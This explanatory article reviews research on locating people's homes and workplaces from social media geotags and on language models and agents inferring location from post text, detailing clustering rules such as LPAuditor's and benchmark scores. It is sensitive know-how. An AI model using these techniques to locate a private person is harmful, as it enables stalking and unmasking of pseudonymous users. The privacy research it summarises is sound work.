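# Can language models find homes and workplaces from public posts? What research on geotags predicts

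## Geotags, posts and the models that read them

A geotag is location data attached to a social media post, either as exact coordinates or as the name of a place. In the 2000s and 2010s, computer scientists who collected public posts from Twitter (now X) and similar services found that a person's geotags together often revealed where that person lived and, less often, where they worked. These two places are a person's key locations. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can read a person's posts in seconds and guess facts that the posts never state. The older findings may not apply to these models, because they usually work from the words and pictures in posts, without coordinates.

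### Coordinates and place labels

Coordinates are a latitude and a longitude, usually from a phone and accurate to metres. A place label is a name without coordinates, such as a country, a city, a neighbourhood or a café. According to *Geo objects*, Twitter's guide for programmers, every geotagged tweet had a place label, which could be anything from a single venue to an entire region, and only some tweets also had exact coordinates.

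According to X's *How to add your location to a Post*, users still pick a label from a list, and the phone app may attach the phone's coordinates too. The label appears under the post, while the coordinates are in the data that outside software can request. Exact coordinates are harder to get than they used to be, partly because Twitter changed its apps in 2015 so that a city label no longer added them automatically. Under rules that X updated in October 2026, software that posts on a user's behalf can attach only a place, and X leaves location out of the data it returns unless the requester asks for it.

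Another difference is that coordinates show where the phone was, while a label shows the place the user chose. Twitter's 2013 page *Places* warned programmers that a tweet tagged with a place might be about that place rather than sent from it.

Suppose Dessa Orlin, a dental hygienist, posts under a pseudonym, mostly about cooking and sometimes about her employer. One Sunday she posts a photo of her soup with coordinates that point to her kitchen. This is an incidental geotag, meaning a location tag on a post about something other than the poster's location. One such tag proves little, since she could be eating at a friend's. Forty within a few metres of each other, on weekday nights and weekend mornings, very likely mark her home. Researchers call a group of posts from one place a cluster, and homes produce large ones. *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer* (Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues,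 2019) reports that, among Twitter users whose homes and workplaces the researchers identified by hand, home clusters held 45% of the tweets on average and work clusters 8%. If Dessa had tagged her posts "Port Ellery" instead of sharing coordinates, the forty tags would reveal only her city.

Most people don't geotag their posts. Ajao, Hong and Liu (2015), in *A survey of location inference techniques on Twitter*, report that under 0.5% of users switched location on. Li (2026), in *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens*, ranks coordinates as the most exact source of location but says geotagged posts are rare on most platforms. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) notes that Reddit, the discussion site that supplies the text for much of the language-model research, has no built-in geography, and few posts there mention a location. ISAAC sorts Reddit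 users only by US state, whereas an earlier method tried to identify their city.

### From the country to the front door

State and city are two levels of granularity, meaning how precise a location answer is. *Not Where You Think* (2026), a study of how to protect photos from location guessing, uses five levels: country, region, city, neighbourhood and specific spot. The table applies these levels to Dessa, with a street address as the specific spot, on the assumption that her posts have already revealed her job and that one resident in 2,000 shares it.

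| Level | Answer for Dessa | Residents | Hygienists among them | What a hostile stranger gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Veldania | 30 million | 15,000 | Knowledge of which police and courts can reach her |
| Region | Marrow Coast | 2 million | 1,000 | Enough local colour to make a threat or a scam convincing |
| City | Port Ellery | 400,000 | 200 | A list of named people short enough to compare with her posts |
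| Neighbourhood | Tanner's Quay | 6,000 | 3 | Her name, near enough, and the streets she uses |
| Street address | 14 Cordwain Street | 2 | 1 | The ability to watch the house or turn up at the door |

Stalking someone at home requires the precision of the bottom row. Unmasking a pseudonym can take a much coarser location, depending on how many people live there. If Dessa lived in Hallow Mere, a town of 900 with a single dental hygienist, the city-level answer would be enough for her employer to know who had been complaining. Details other than a job can also identify someone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that a zip code, a birth date and a gender single out 87% of the US population. A zip code is roughly a neighbourhood, so a method that can't find someone's street can still do serious harm.

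The risk of an exact answer also depends on the place. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, sort a model's answers about photos into three levels: no answer or something vaguer than a country, a country or city, and an exact place. They then ask which level suits the photo. Naming the exact place may be fine for a public landmark, and useful to a tourist, but for a private residential scene it can reveal something the owner never meant to share. A high score on photos of landmarks is therefore weak evidence about homes, even though both kinds of answer count as "exact".

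### How researchers score an answer

To score a method, researchers need answers they take as correct, called the ground truth. These are hard to get for the homes of people with pseudonymous accounts, because no register links the accounts to addresses. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made their own for *Beyond Memorization*, an early test of language models at guessing personal facts. Members of the team read 520 Reddit profiles, recorded each person's location, age, occupation and other details where they could, and rated how sure they were. They labelled a quarter of the data a second time, and where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 answers. That is good agreement, but both labellers could still be wrong if a poster had lied or moved away, and a model that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

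Suppose a test covers 100 people whose home city the researchers know. A method names a city for 60 of them, gets 48 right, and abstains, or gives no answer, for the other 40 because the evidence is weak. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 48 out of 60, or 80%. Its recall, the share of all the people tested whose city it gets right, is 48 out of 100, or 48%. A stricter version of the method might answer for only 20 people and get 19 right, which would raise precision to 95% and lower recall to 19%. If a method never abstains, its precision and recall are equal.

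A method with low recall misses most people's homes and workplaces. If its precision is low, some of the addresses it returns belong to strangers, and anyone who acts on those addresses will go to the wrong place.

Precision in this sense doesn't measure how specific an answer is. If the test asks only for a country, "Veldania" is a correct answer for Dessa, and a method could reach 100% precision without ever naming a town. When the ground truth was "Cleveland, Ohio" and a model answered "Ohio", Staab and colleagues counted the answer separately, as less specific but not wrong. A location score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level, such as country or town, at which the researchers marked answers.

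### What a model receives

A language model by itself receives only what somebody puts into its input, which is nearly always the text of the posts, often the images, and sometimes the dates and place labels. Small choices about this input change the task. Staab and colleagues gave their models the text of Reddit comments but not the names of the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), which the human labellers could see. The humans had needed those names for 51 of the labels, since a forum devoted to one city is a strong hint. GPT-4, the best model, worked out many of the 51 from the text alone.

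A photo file can contain a geotag, but the geotag does not reach the main commercial models. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to using images with Claude, states that Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI tells developers that its models do not process an image's original file name or metadata. Unless someone supplies the coordinates as text, the model has to work from what the picture shows. Li lists road signs, architectural style, terrain and storefronts as the usual clues.

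Location is more ambiguous in text than in coordinates. A survey by Ajao and colleagues separates four kinds of location on Twitter: the place a tweet names, the place it is about, the place the user sent it from, and the place listed in the user's profile. Coordinates directly give the place the tweet was sent from, while words mostly give the places it names or is about. A tweet that names a city therefore does not show that its author lives there or was there at the time. Dessa might write about Port Ellery because she grew up there, or because its football team lost. The profile is not much more reliable, since one study in the survey found that 34% of users had entered a false or fictitious location.

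An agent is a language model that can take steps by itself, such as searching the web or a map, so it can use facts that the posts do not contain. Dessa's remark that the tram outside her clinic stops running at nine doesn't help a reader who does not know Port Ellery's trams, but an agent can look up a timetable. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the gain for photos by giving a model tools such as reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online. Their agent improved on language models without the tools by just over 11% at country level, but by only about 5% at the finer levels that matter most for finding a home.

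Agents can also try to identify a person instead of a place. Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous account to a named person, and Lermen and colleagues tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The team removed direct identifiers from each profile and asked an agent to find the name. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly and abstained on 86, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. (The three counts add up to 337, not 338.) The researchers acknowledge that people who link their own LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most pseudonymous users. This test did not measure whether the agent could find homes.

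### Inference, memory and search

Attribute inference means working out a personal fact that the text does not state. Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment complaining about a nasty intersection on the way to work, where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 answered Melbourne because drivers there are known for that manoeuvre. The clue is not enough to identify which Melbourne intersection the writer meant.

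Inference differs from memorisation, in which a model repeats a passage of its training data word for word. If a web page with Dessa's name and address had been in that data, the model might reproduce it. Memorisation can expose only what the training data contained, but inference works on any text that somebody supplies, including a post from this morning by a person who appears nowhere in the training data.

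A model could score well on old Reddit comments by reciting text it memorized in training, so Staab and colleagues tested for this. They gave the models the first part of each of the 720 longest comments in their collection and compared the models' continuations with the original text. The close matches included two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a paragraph of law, all of which appear in many places online. The team could not test the two Claude models in its study. For the other models, the results make recitation an unlikely explanation of the scores.

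A model can also locate someone by searching the web. In *Position*, a paper on where the privacy risks of language models lie, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) distinguish this gathering of public facts from repeating training data and from inferring something like a location from the material the model is given. Of the 1,322 privacy papers they counted from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. Inference, search and leaks through agents together made up less than 8%, so the evidence on finding homes comes from a small and recent part of the field.

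### The question and three answers

Researchers have used coordinates to find people's homes and workplaces, and there are three views on whether a general-purpose language model can do the same by reading a person's public posts. The first is that it can, because small clues in ordinary posts add up much as repeated coordinates did. The second is that words and pictures can't replace coordinates, because they seldom pin down a private address, however many of them there are. The third is that models identify the person first and then look up the location, so the posts are useful mainly for working out the person's name.

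## How homes and workplaces are inferred from geotags

Most people sleep in one place, work in another and return to both for months, so their posts cluster in a few spots at predictable hours. Researchers' methods for inferring homes and workplaces from this pattern need only the coordinates and time of each post, not its words or pictures.

### Local time, clusters and labels

Nearly all the methods first convert the time of each post to local time, because a lunchtime post can appear to be from the middle of the night in UTC. They then group nearby coordinates into clusters. A single home produces scattered points because phone readings can be off by tens of metres and people post from the garden as well as indoors. If the grouping distance is too small, one home splits into several clusters, and if it is too large, the home merges with a bar across the road. Finally, they label each cluster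 by the hours when it is active. Activity at night and on weekends suggests a home, and activity during weekday working hours suggests a workplace.

*Urban transport systems shape experiences of social segregation* (2025), a study of phone data from China, applies a strict version of this method. The study grouped points within 50 metres and ignored stops shorter than 15 minutes. It defined home as the place where a person's phone spent the most time between 21:00 and 06:00, provided the phone had been there at least 25 times in 30 days. For a workplace, it required visits between 09:00 and 17:00 on at least four out of five workdays.

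Those thresholds suit phones that report their position all day. Hardly anyone geotags 25 posts from home in a month, so researchers who work with posts have to accept weaker evidence.

### From cars to phone masts to tweets

The early tests used much denser data than posts provide. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (2007), Krumm lent GPS receivers to volunteers, who left them on their dashboards for at least two weeks. The receivers typically recorded a position every six seconds while the car was moving. Krumm then tried to find the homes of 172 drivers. He had their real addresses from a survey, so he could measure how far off each guess was.

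Three simple rules for finding a driver's home did almost equally well. Taking the car's last stop of each day before 3 a.m. gave a median error of 60.7 metres. The largest cluster of stops and the median position weighted by how long the car stayed at each point both gave 66.6 metres. A more sophisticated rule, which used the likelihood of being at home at each time of day, had a median error of 2.4 kilometres.

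An estimate that is 60 metres off may point to a house three doors away. Krumm also had trouble turning coordinates into addresses. The lookup service matched only 1.2% of the recorded points to the drivers' own homes, which is implausibly few, and Krumm suspected that it usually returned the wrong address. This is probably one reason Krumm could name only about 5% of the drivers.

Phone companies hold location data on far more people, but it is much coarser. In *Identifying Important Places in People's Lives from Cellular Network Data*, Isaacman, Becker and colleagues (2011) used records of which mast a phone connected to when its owner called or texted. They grouped masts within a mile of each other and ranked the groups by the number of days the phone had used them. Counting days works better than counting calls, because a traveller can make dozens of calls from a hotel in one evening.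 Some later methods for tweets also count days or weeks, while others count tweets.

Isaacman and colleagues defined a home roughly as the cluster with the most activity at weekends and between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. They defined a workplace as a cluster with a lot of activity on weekday afternoons and little during home hours. They tested these rules on 19 volunteers who had reported their real homes and workplaces. The median error was 0.90 miles (about 1.4 km) for homes and 0.83 miles (1.3 km) for workplaces. Much of that error comes from the distance to the phone masts, since even the mast nearest to a volunteer's home was typically 0.61 miles away.

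Homes and workplaces differed more in their largest errors than in their medians. At the 95th percentile, the error was 3.9 miles for homes and 21 miles for workplaces, because a few volunteers hardly used their phones at work. With 19 volunteers, that percentile reflects only one or two people, but the same problem occurs in larger studies of tweets.

A tweet's coordinates are more exact than a mast's position, but they exist only when somebody chooses to post. *Assessing the Potential of Ride-Sharing Using Mobile and Social Data* (2013) applied the mast method to geotagged tweets from New York and Los Angeles. The 75th-percentile error was 76% lower for homes and 59% lower for workplaces than Isaacman and colleagues had reported.

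*Identification of Key Locations based on Online Social Network Activity* (Efstathiades, Antoniades and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for finding Twitter users' homes and workplaces. It divides the weekday into rest (02:00 to 08:00), active (08:00 to 19:00) and leisure hours. For the workplace, it picks the place where the user tweeted on the most days during active hours. It picks the home in the same way from rest and leisure hours, but a day with a tweet in rest hours counts about twice as much as a day with one in leisure hours. The team chose these weights because users sent about 74% of their rest-hour tweets from home, but only 36% of their leisure-hour tweets.

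To test the method, the team searched for users who had put a postcode or exact coordinates in their profiles. The method found the right postcode for 81% of these users in the Netherlands, 70% in Los Angeles County and 68% in London. Picking the place with the most tweets was right for 69%, 55% and 47%. For more than 85% of the homes the method found, 10 to 20 tweets were enough. For workplaces, the researchers matched 317 people's Twitter accounts with the employers on their LinkedIn profiles. They identified the right area, two kilometres in radius, for 63% of these people.

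A postcode is still much less precise than a home address. The average postcode area in these datasets had a radius of 2.4 to 2.8 kilometres. Drakonakis and colleagues calculate that the average postcode area in Los Angeles County has more than 37,000 residents, which makes it coarser than Dessa Orlin's neighbourhood of 6,000.

The choice of hours can also matter. *Estimating Local Commuting Patterns From Geolocated Twitter Data* (2016) suggests 10:00 to 15:00 for work and 20:00 to 23:00 for home, because these narrower windows leave out many tweets people send while commuting.

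Hossain, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring Fine-grained Details on User Activities and Home Location from Social Media*, tried to place homes within 100-by-100-metre squares for users with as few as five geotagged tweets. They found that the largest cluster may well not be the home if someone posts almost as often from a second place. Treating the largest cluster as the home reached 70% accuracy only for users whose top location led the next one by about 50 percentage points, and most users had a smaller lead.

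Their own method combined 32 features of each location, such as how active it was late at night and how often it was the day's last stop. It gave no answer when no location scored above a threshold. With the threshold set for 70% accuracy, it gave an answer for 71% of users in New York, so it correctly identified the homes of roughly half of all users there.

### How LPAuditor finds an address

Drakonakis and colleagues tried to find the postal addresses of homes and workplaces. Their program, LPAuditor, looks up an address for each geotagged tweet and groups tweets with the same address. Where the lookup finds no address, as on many university campuses, the program groups tweets located within 30 metres of each other.

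LPAuditor then corrects a common error, in which tweets from one home end up at two or three neighbouring addresses because the phone's reading was slightly off or the user was just leaving the house. It takes the cluster with the most tweets in an area and merges it with any smaller cluster whose centre is within 50 metres. The researchers based this distance on a US rule about how accurately phone networks must locate emergency callers.

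The program uses only weekend tweets to find the home. It shortlists the five clusters that were active on the most weekends and picks the one whose tweets cover the widest spread of hours, because people post from home from early until late but tend to visit a gym or a church at particular times. Efstathiades and colleagues had instead discarded weekend tweets, because people's weekend behaviour differs from their weekday routine.

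To find a workplace, LPAuditor uses tweets from all days of the week. It excludes the home cluster and shortlists the five others that were active in the most weeks. It estimates a usual shift for each cluster by taking the first and last tweet of every day with more than one tweet and keeping the hours that recur on more than half of those days. If more than a fifth of the days at a cluster run past ten hours, it rules the cluster out, because few people work such long days so often. It then picks the remaining cluster with the most active weeks as the workplace.

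Earlier methods assumed the same working hours for everyone. Because LPAuditor estimates the hours separately for each person, it can also find the workplace of a nurse on night shifts.

Suppose Dessa shared coordinates on 200 posts over a year, which merge into the five clusters below. The shares for her home (45%) and her clinic (8%) match the averages that Drakonakis and colleagues found.

| Cluster | Posts | Weekends active | Weekend hours covered | Weeks active | Usual hours |
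|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Cordwain Street | 90 | 38 | 07:00–01:00 | 46 | No pattern |
| Café | 44 | 9 | 09:00–11:00 | 24 | 07:00–08:00 |
| Gym | 28 | 8 | 10:00–12:00 | 17 | 18:00–19:00 |
| Her sister's house | 22 | 14 | 12:00–19:00 | 14 | 12:00–19:00 |
| Dental clinic | 16 | 2 | 09:00–13:00 | 12 | 08:00–17:00 |

The program shortlists all five clusters as possible homes. It then correctly picks Cordwain Street because that cluster covers the most hours of the weekend day, 18, compared with seven for her sister's house, which comes second.

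To find Dessa's workplace, the program sets Cordwain Street aside and compares the other four places. None of them regularly spans more than ten hours, so it keeps all four. The café has the most active weeks, 24 against the clinic's 12, so the program wrongly reports that she works there. She likes to photograph her coffee before her shift, but at the clinic her hands are usually too busy for her to post. If she had posted from the clinic in 25 different weeks, the program would have identified it correctly.

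Dessa's case also shows why merging matters. Suppose the lookup had assigned 40 of her 90 home posts to number 14, 28 to number 12 and 22 to number 16. Without merging, the café, with 44 posts, would have been her largest cluster, and the rule "largest cluster is home" would have mistaken it for her home.

### The scores, and where the gain comes from

Drakonakis and colleagues tested LPAuditor on 2,047 Twitter users in the United States whose homes they had worked out by reading what the users wrote from each place. Of these users, 1,004 were heavy geotaggers, from the roughly 2% of users with the most geotags, and 1,043 were light ones, with 10 to 250 geotagged tweets each. The program found the homes of 926 heavy geotaggers (92.2%) and 969 light ones (92.9%).

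The workplace scores come from far fewer people. The researchers had established workplaces for only 298 of the heavy geotaggers and 92 of the light ones, and LPAuditor got 164 (55.0%) and 53 (57.6%) of them right. The paper's introduction gives overall figures of 92.5% for homes and 55.6% for workplaces straight after mentioning the 2,047 users, so readers could easily think both figures cover all of them, but the workplace figure covers only 390.

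The paper calls these scores precision, but they are the share of all the test users whom the program located correctly, which is recall.

The researchers also applied earlier rules to the same users. The table shows selected results as the percentage of users located correctly.

| Rule | Neighbouring clusters merged? | Heavy geotaggers | Light geotaggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home: largest cluster | No | 72.3 | 67.8 |
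| Home: most tweets between midnight and 07:00 | No | 69.3 | 54.7 |
| Home: last place of the day, before 03:00 | No | 73.3 | 64.8 |
| Home: Efstathiades and colleagues | No | 73.1 | 64.9 |
| Home: LPAuditor | No | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Home: LPAuditor | Yes | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Work: second-largest cluster | No | 18.5 | 22.8 |
| Work: Efstathiades and colleagues | No | 33.2 | 48.9 |
| Work: LPAuditor | No | 32.2 | 30.4 |
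| Work: LPAuditor | Yes | 55.0 | 57.6 |

Without merging, LPAuditor's rule for homes beats picking the largest cluster by only 1.4 percentage points for heavy geotaggers and 1.5 for light ones. Merging adds another 18.5 points for heavy geotaggers and 23.6 for light ones. For workplaces, LPAuditor without merging does worse than the older rule of Efstathiades and colleagues, by a point for heavy geotaggers and 18.5 points for light ones.

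The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier rules because the researchers ran them only on unmerged clusters. They did this to stay close to the original designs, but Krumm's version of the largest-cluster rule had joined clusters up to 100 metres apart. Efstathiades and colleagues had worked with whole postcodes, so they didn't need to distinguish between neighbouring houses.

The paper's figures show that the simplest rule, picking the cluster with the most posts, would have found most users' homes if all the posts from one building had first been merged into one cluster. Among the homes that LPAuditor found, 806 of the heavy geotaggers' and 911 of the light geotaggers' were the user's largest cluster after merging. Picking that cluster would therefore have been right for at least 80% of heavy geotaggers and 87% of light ones. LPAuditor's analysis of weekend hours adds at most 12 percentage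 points for heavy geotaggers and 6 for light ones.

The researchers also ran the program on users outside the test to check that it worked for them too, and examined 100 of the results by hand. They confirmed 89 of the homes and could not settle the other 11. For workplaces, they judged 45 right and 30 wrong and could not tell for 25. These results are close to the main scores, though the sample is small and the same team did the checking.

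The program ran quickly and needed only free public data. On an ordinary desktop computer, it took less than 52 seconds for half of a sample of 1,000 users. Jason Polakis, one of the researchers, told The Register (2019) that the team would not release the code because it could be misused. That decision also makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

### Why workplaces are harder

Workplaces are harder to find than homes, mainly because people post less from work. On average, 8% of a user's tweets come from the workplace, against 45% from home. Cafés, restaurants and gyms also attract repeated visits at regular hours, and a person may well post more from them than from work. Of the 164 workplaces that LPAuditor found among heavy geotaggers, seven were the user's largest cluster, 79 the second-largest, 47 the third-largest and 31 ranked lower, so always picking the cluster of a given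 rank would miss more than half of them.

Errors also carry over from one step to the next. LPAuditor removes the home before it searches for the workplace, so if it picks the wrong home, the real one stays on the list of possible workplaces. Some people have no separate workplace. For a student, the program may return the building where they have classes, which isn't a workplace but could be just as useful to a stalker.

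A higher score for finding workplaces can reflect an easier test. Efstathiades and colleagues found 63% of people's workplaces, compared with LPAuditor's 55% to 58%, but they counted any answer in the right two-kilometre area as correct. When Drakonakis and colleagues applied the same method to addresses, without merging, they found 33% of heavy geotaggers' workplaces and 49% of light geotaggers'.

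LPAuditor also doesn't use what people write at a place, which is the best evidence for telling a workplace from a café. The researchers did use it to establish the right answers. They counted a tweet that mentioned "my boss" as evidence of a workplace, and one about having just taken a shower as evidence of a home. Two researchers labelled the places independently and rarely disagreed.

LPAuditor did use words for another task, detecting visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship and strip clubs. A user whose coordinates are near a clinic may only have walked past, so the program checked whether the most distinctive words in the tweets fitted the kind of place nearby. It flagged 545 clusters among the test users. The researchers read the tweets and judged that 438 of these clusters really referred to such a place, a precision of 80%.

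In these cases the coordinates often supplied the more sensitive detail. Suppose Dessa writes that she is sick of waiting for her results. She could mean an exam or a blood test, but coordinates at a fertility clinic would reveal far more than the post's text.

### What people can work out by eye

People can sometimes find a home from coordinates without software. *I Know Where You Live* (Liccardi, Abdul-Rahman and Chen, 2016), a study from MIT and Oxford, collected geotagged tweets from volunteers in the Boston area. The volunteers themselves labelled the places as home, work, leisure or transport, so the ground truth is unusually good.

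The researchers then showed 45 people in Oxford, chosen so that they would not know Boston, where and when 27 volunteers had tweeted, but never the text of the tweets. The participants saw the locations and times on a map, on an animated map or in a table with street names. They had to classify each location in question as one of the four kinds of place.

The MIT News article *We know where you live* reports that participants with maps recognised homes about 65% of the time and workplaces nearly 70%. With only the table, they recognised about 70% of workplaces but just under half of homes. Random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time.

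More data helped, but not consistently. With five days of tweets, participants identified more than 85% of workplaces, but with three days they generally did worse than with one. Three days of tweets may include some unusual trips without enough other days to show that they are unusual. The researchers also took the one-day, three-day and five-day samples from different weeks, so differences between those weeks may have affected the results.

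According to MIT News, as few as eight tweets in a single day can reveal a person's home and workplace. That may be true of someone with a very regular day, but the test was easier than a real search because the researchers pointed to a location and asked what it was. LPAuditor had to choose one address from all the places a person had tweeted from, and half of the heavy geotaggers had more than 140 clusters.

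The participants found workplaces easier to identify than homes, whereas LPAuditor found them much harder. This is most likely because the Boston study used only weekdays and its volunteers posted a lot from work. In the five-day samples, about 46% of the locations were homes, almost the same share as in the LPAuditor study, and about 36% were workplaces, more than four times the LPAuditor share. Six of the 27 volunteers had no work locations in those five days, so they could not lower the score for workplaces. Workplaces are hard to find for people who rarely post from them, but may be as exposed as homes for people who tweet at their desks all week.

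### Checks against real addresses

Researchers still use these rules, mostly to study traffic and cities. *Trackintel* (2022), a free software library for analysing people's movements, includes an adapted version of Efstathiades and colleagues' rule. It also includes a quicker rule that labels the most visited place as home and the second most visited as work. On LPAuditor's test users, the same shortcut, applied to tweet counts without merging, found about 70% of homes but only about 20% of workplaces.

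Few people who apply such rules can check the results against real addresses. *Comparison of home detection algorithms using smartphone GPS data* (2024) tested five methods on eight sets of phone data and found that two did consistently worse than the rest. Its researchers had no true home locations to compare with, so they judged the methods by indirect measures. The Chinese transport study compared its results with the national census. Such a comparison can show that the totals are plausible, but not that any one person's home is right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

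Better tests have started to appear for phone data. *HoWDe* (2025) uses the self-reported homes and workplaces of 4,599 people, along with expert labels for another 500. It reports that the reliability of the usual rules is still unclear and that researchers don't agree on which rule or settings to use. *Design and Validation of a Grid-based Home Detection via Stay-Time (GHOST) Software* (2026) reports an average error of 22.3 metres with the best settings, measured against the real homes of ten volunteers. That is close enough to pick out a house on many streets, but the method used phone location tracks, which are usually far denser than a person's public posts.

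## The case that language models can do the same from text

People who would never share their coordinates still complain online about the commute, the neighbour's dog or the bakery that has run out of bread, some of them for years. The argument for language models matching geotag methods is that these remarks can replace coordinates because they come from the same regular routine. Someone who sleeps in one place and works in another will keep mentioning both, and a model can read everything that person has posted.

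### Words that label a place

Drakonakis and colleagues used the text of tweets as well as geotags to establish which cluster was a user's home. They searched for phrases such as "I'm home" and "at the office", then read everything the user had posted from that place. If they found only indirect hints, such as a mention of a shower, they required at least two. They also read the tweets from each user's ten largest clusters, which helped them tell a current home from a former one or from the parents' house. The work took more than six weeks, although the researchers describe the judgement as fairly straightforward for a person.

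A language model could do that reading, and it would help most with workplaces, where LPAuditor was weakest. LPAuditor mistook Dessa Orlin's café for her workplace. The text of her posts would have revealed the mistake, since at the café she writes about coffee before her shift and at the clinic she writes about her boss. A model with both the coordinates and the text would probably find more workplaces than LPAuditor did.

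Even with careful reading, the researchers established a workplace for fewer than one in five of their test users. They may have missed some, but many people evidently post little or nothing from work that shows they work there.

The coordinates also showed where each place was, without anyone having to read the posts. "Just took a shower" shows that a place is somebody's home, but not where the home is. A model without coordinates has to get both facts from the posts, and some of these invented posts by Dessa supply both.

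| Dessa's post | Kind of place | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Finally home, shower, then soup" | Home | No clue |
| "The night ferry's horn woke me at five again" | Home, since she was asleep | Near a harbour with a night ferry |
| "My boss has banned coffee at the front desk" | Work | No clue |
| "Three full trams went past before I could get home from the clinic" | Work | Near a tram stop |

A model that has information about which coastal cities have both trams and a night ferry might trace these posts to Port Ellery, and perhaps to the streets around the harbour. This works only if people leave enough clues of this kind and models have enough information about ordinary places to recognise them.

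### The Reddit experiment

Staab and colleagues first tested that idea in a 2023 study. They started with more than a billion Reddit posts from 2012 to early 2016 and kept comments from 381 forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. Many of these forums were about a particular city, state or country. The team then drew users at random and built a set of 520 profiles with 5,814 comments, or about 11 each. The longest profiles were about four and a half pages.

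The team's labels cover eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of birth and current location. The labellers recorded a location for 251 profiles and rated how hard each location was to work out.

| Difficulty | What the labeller needed | Example of a clue | Location labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only to read it | The poster names the city | 73 |
| 2 | Simple reading | A nickname for the city and the name of its park | 71 |
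| 3 | Some thought | Singaporean slang | 58 |
| 4 | A web search | A local ice-cream shop | 37 |
| 5 | A web search and considerable effort | Two streets that cross | 12 |

The two easiest groups contain 144 of the 251 labels. More than half of the location test therefore measured whether a model could recognize locations that people had more or less stated, and the rest measured whether it could infer them.

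The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta one person's dated comments at a time and asked for three guesses at each attribute, most likely first. They scored the guesses only on the 1,066 of 1,184 labels that the labellers had been at least quite certain about. GPT-4 did best, with its first guess right for 85.5% of the labels and one of its three guesses right for 95.2%. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51%, and the largest got 66%.

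GPT-4's first guess at location was right 86.2% of the time, or for 200 of 232 labels. The paper shows the other eight models' location scores only in a chart. GPT-4 was more accurate on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), and least accurate on income (62.5%).

GPT-4 traced the hook-turn comment to Melbourne. In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane, which keeps cars off the tram tracks. GPT-4 recognised the phrase without looking anything up, though most readers elsewhere would overlook it. The comment also mentions a commute, which links the city to the writer's daily routine. To avoid exposing anyone, Staab and colleagues wrote the comment themselves, modelling it on real ones.

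The scores by difficulty suggest that such knowledge matters in general. For a group of five attributes that included location, GPT-4 got 77.9% of the labels right at level 3 and 84.2% at level 4, where the human labellers had often needed a search engine. It got 69.2% right at level 5, but only about a dozen labels were that hard. GPT-4 also did not depend on place names. It still got about 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had masked every location the tool could detect.

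### What counted as the right place

How well these results support the comparison with geotags depends on what the researchers accepted as a location. They told labellers to record the most precise place they could work out, and gave San Francisco as an example of a sufficient answer. Labellers who found a street or district also had to give the city. Nearly all the examples in the paper are cities, and the paper does not report how many labels were more or less precise than a city.

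The researchers gave no credit for answers broader than the label but accepted more specific ones. If the label was the United Kingdom and the model answered "London, UK", they counted the answer as correct, even though the person might have lived in Leeds.

The 86% is therefore mainly a score for naming the right city, whereas LPAuditor's 92% was for finding the right postal address. For Dessa, the right city narrows the search to 400,000 people and the right address to two.

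The experiment's occupation attribute records what people do, such as "teacher", and GPT-4 got 71.6% of those labels right. The experiment did not test whether models could identify where people work.

The comments sometimes contained finer clues than the scoring needed. In the labelling guidelines, the example for the hardest level is a mention of two crossing streets in Portland. That mention could have placed the writer in a particular neighbourhood, at least for part of the day, but the labeller only had to identify the city. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could usually find the city, but not how much more precisely it could have located the writers.

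### The same test on newer models

Staab and colleagues did not publish the Reddit comments, for privacy reasons, so other teams could not repeat the test on them. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They created profiles of 300 fictional people, gave each profile to a language model and had the models talk to one another in simulated Reddit threads. The dataset contains 7,823 comments, and the correct attributes are known because the team chose them beforehand.

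Forty people who tried to tell SynthPAI's comments from genuine Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. This doesn't show that the comments reveal as much personal information as genuine ones do. The team prompted the models to let their profiles show strongly without stating any attribute outright, and it chose topics likely to draw out personal details. SynthPAI therefore probably has fewer plain statements than Reddit and more hints. Other language models may also detect these hints unusually easily because a language model wrote them.

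Yukhymenko and colleagues ran Staab and colleagues' test on 18 models. GPT-4 again came first, correctly inferring 76% of all attributes and 80.0% of locations. Its location score was about six points lower than on real comments.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison of models at inferring location in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. They tested six models on SynthPAI with three methods. The first was Staab and colleagues' method, in which the model reads all the comments at once. The second gave the model more detailed instructions, which raised location scores by less than two points at best. The third was their own system, AutoProfiler, in which one copy of a model plans, another collects comments in batches of ten, a third extracts personal details and a fourth checks them for contradictions. The table gives the percentage of locations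 each model got right with Staab and colleagues' method and with AutoProfiler.

| Model | Reading everything at once | AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 66.3 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3 | 71.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen 2 | 76.9 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4 | 80.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 89.7 |

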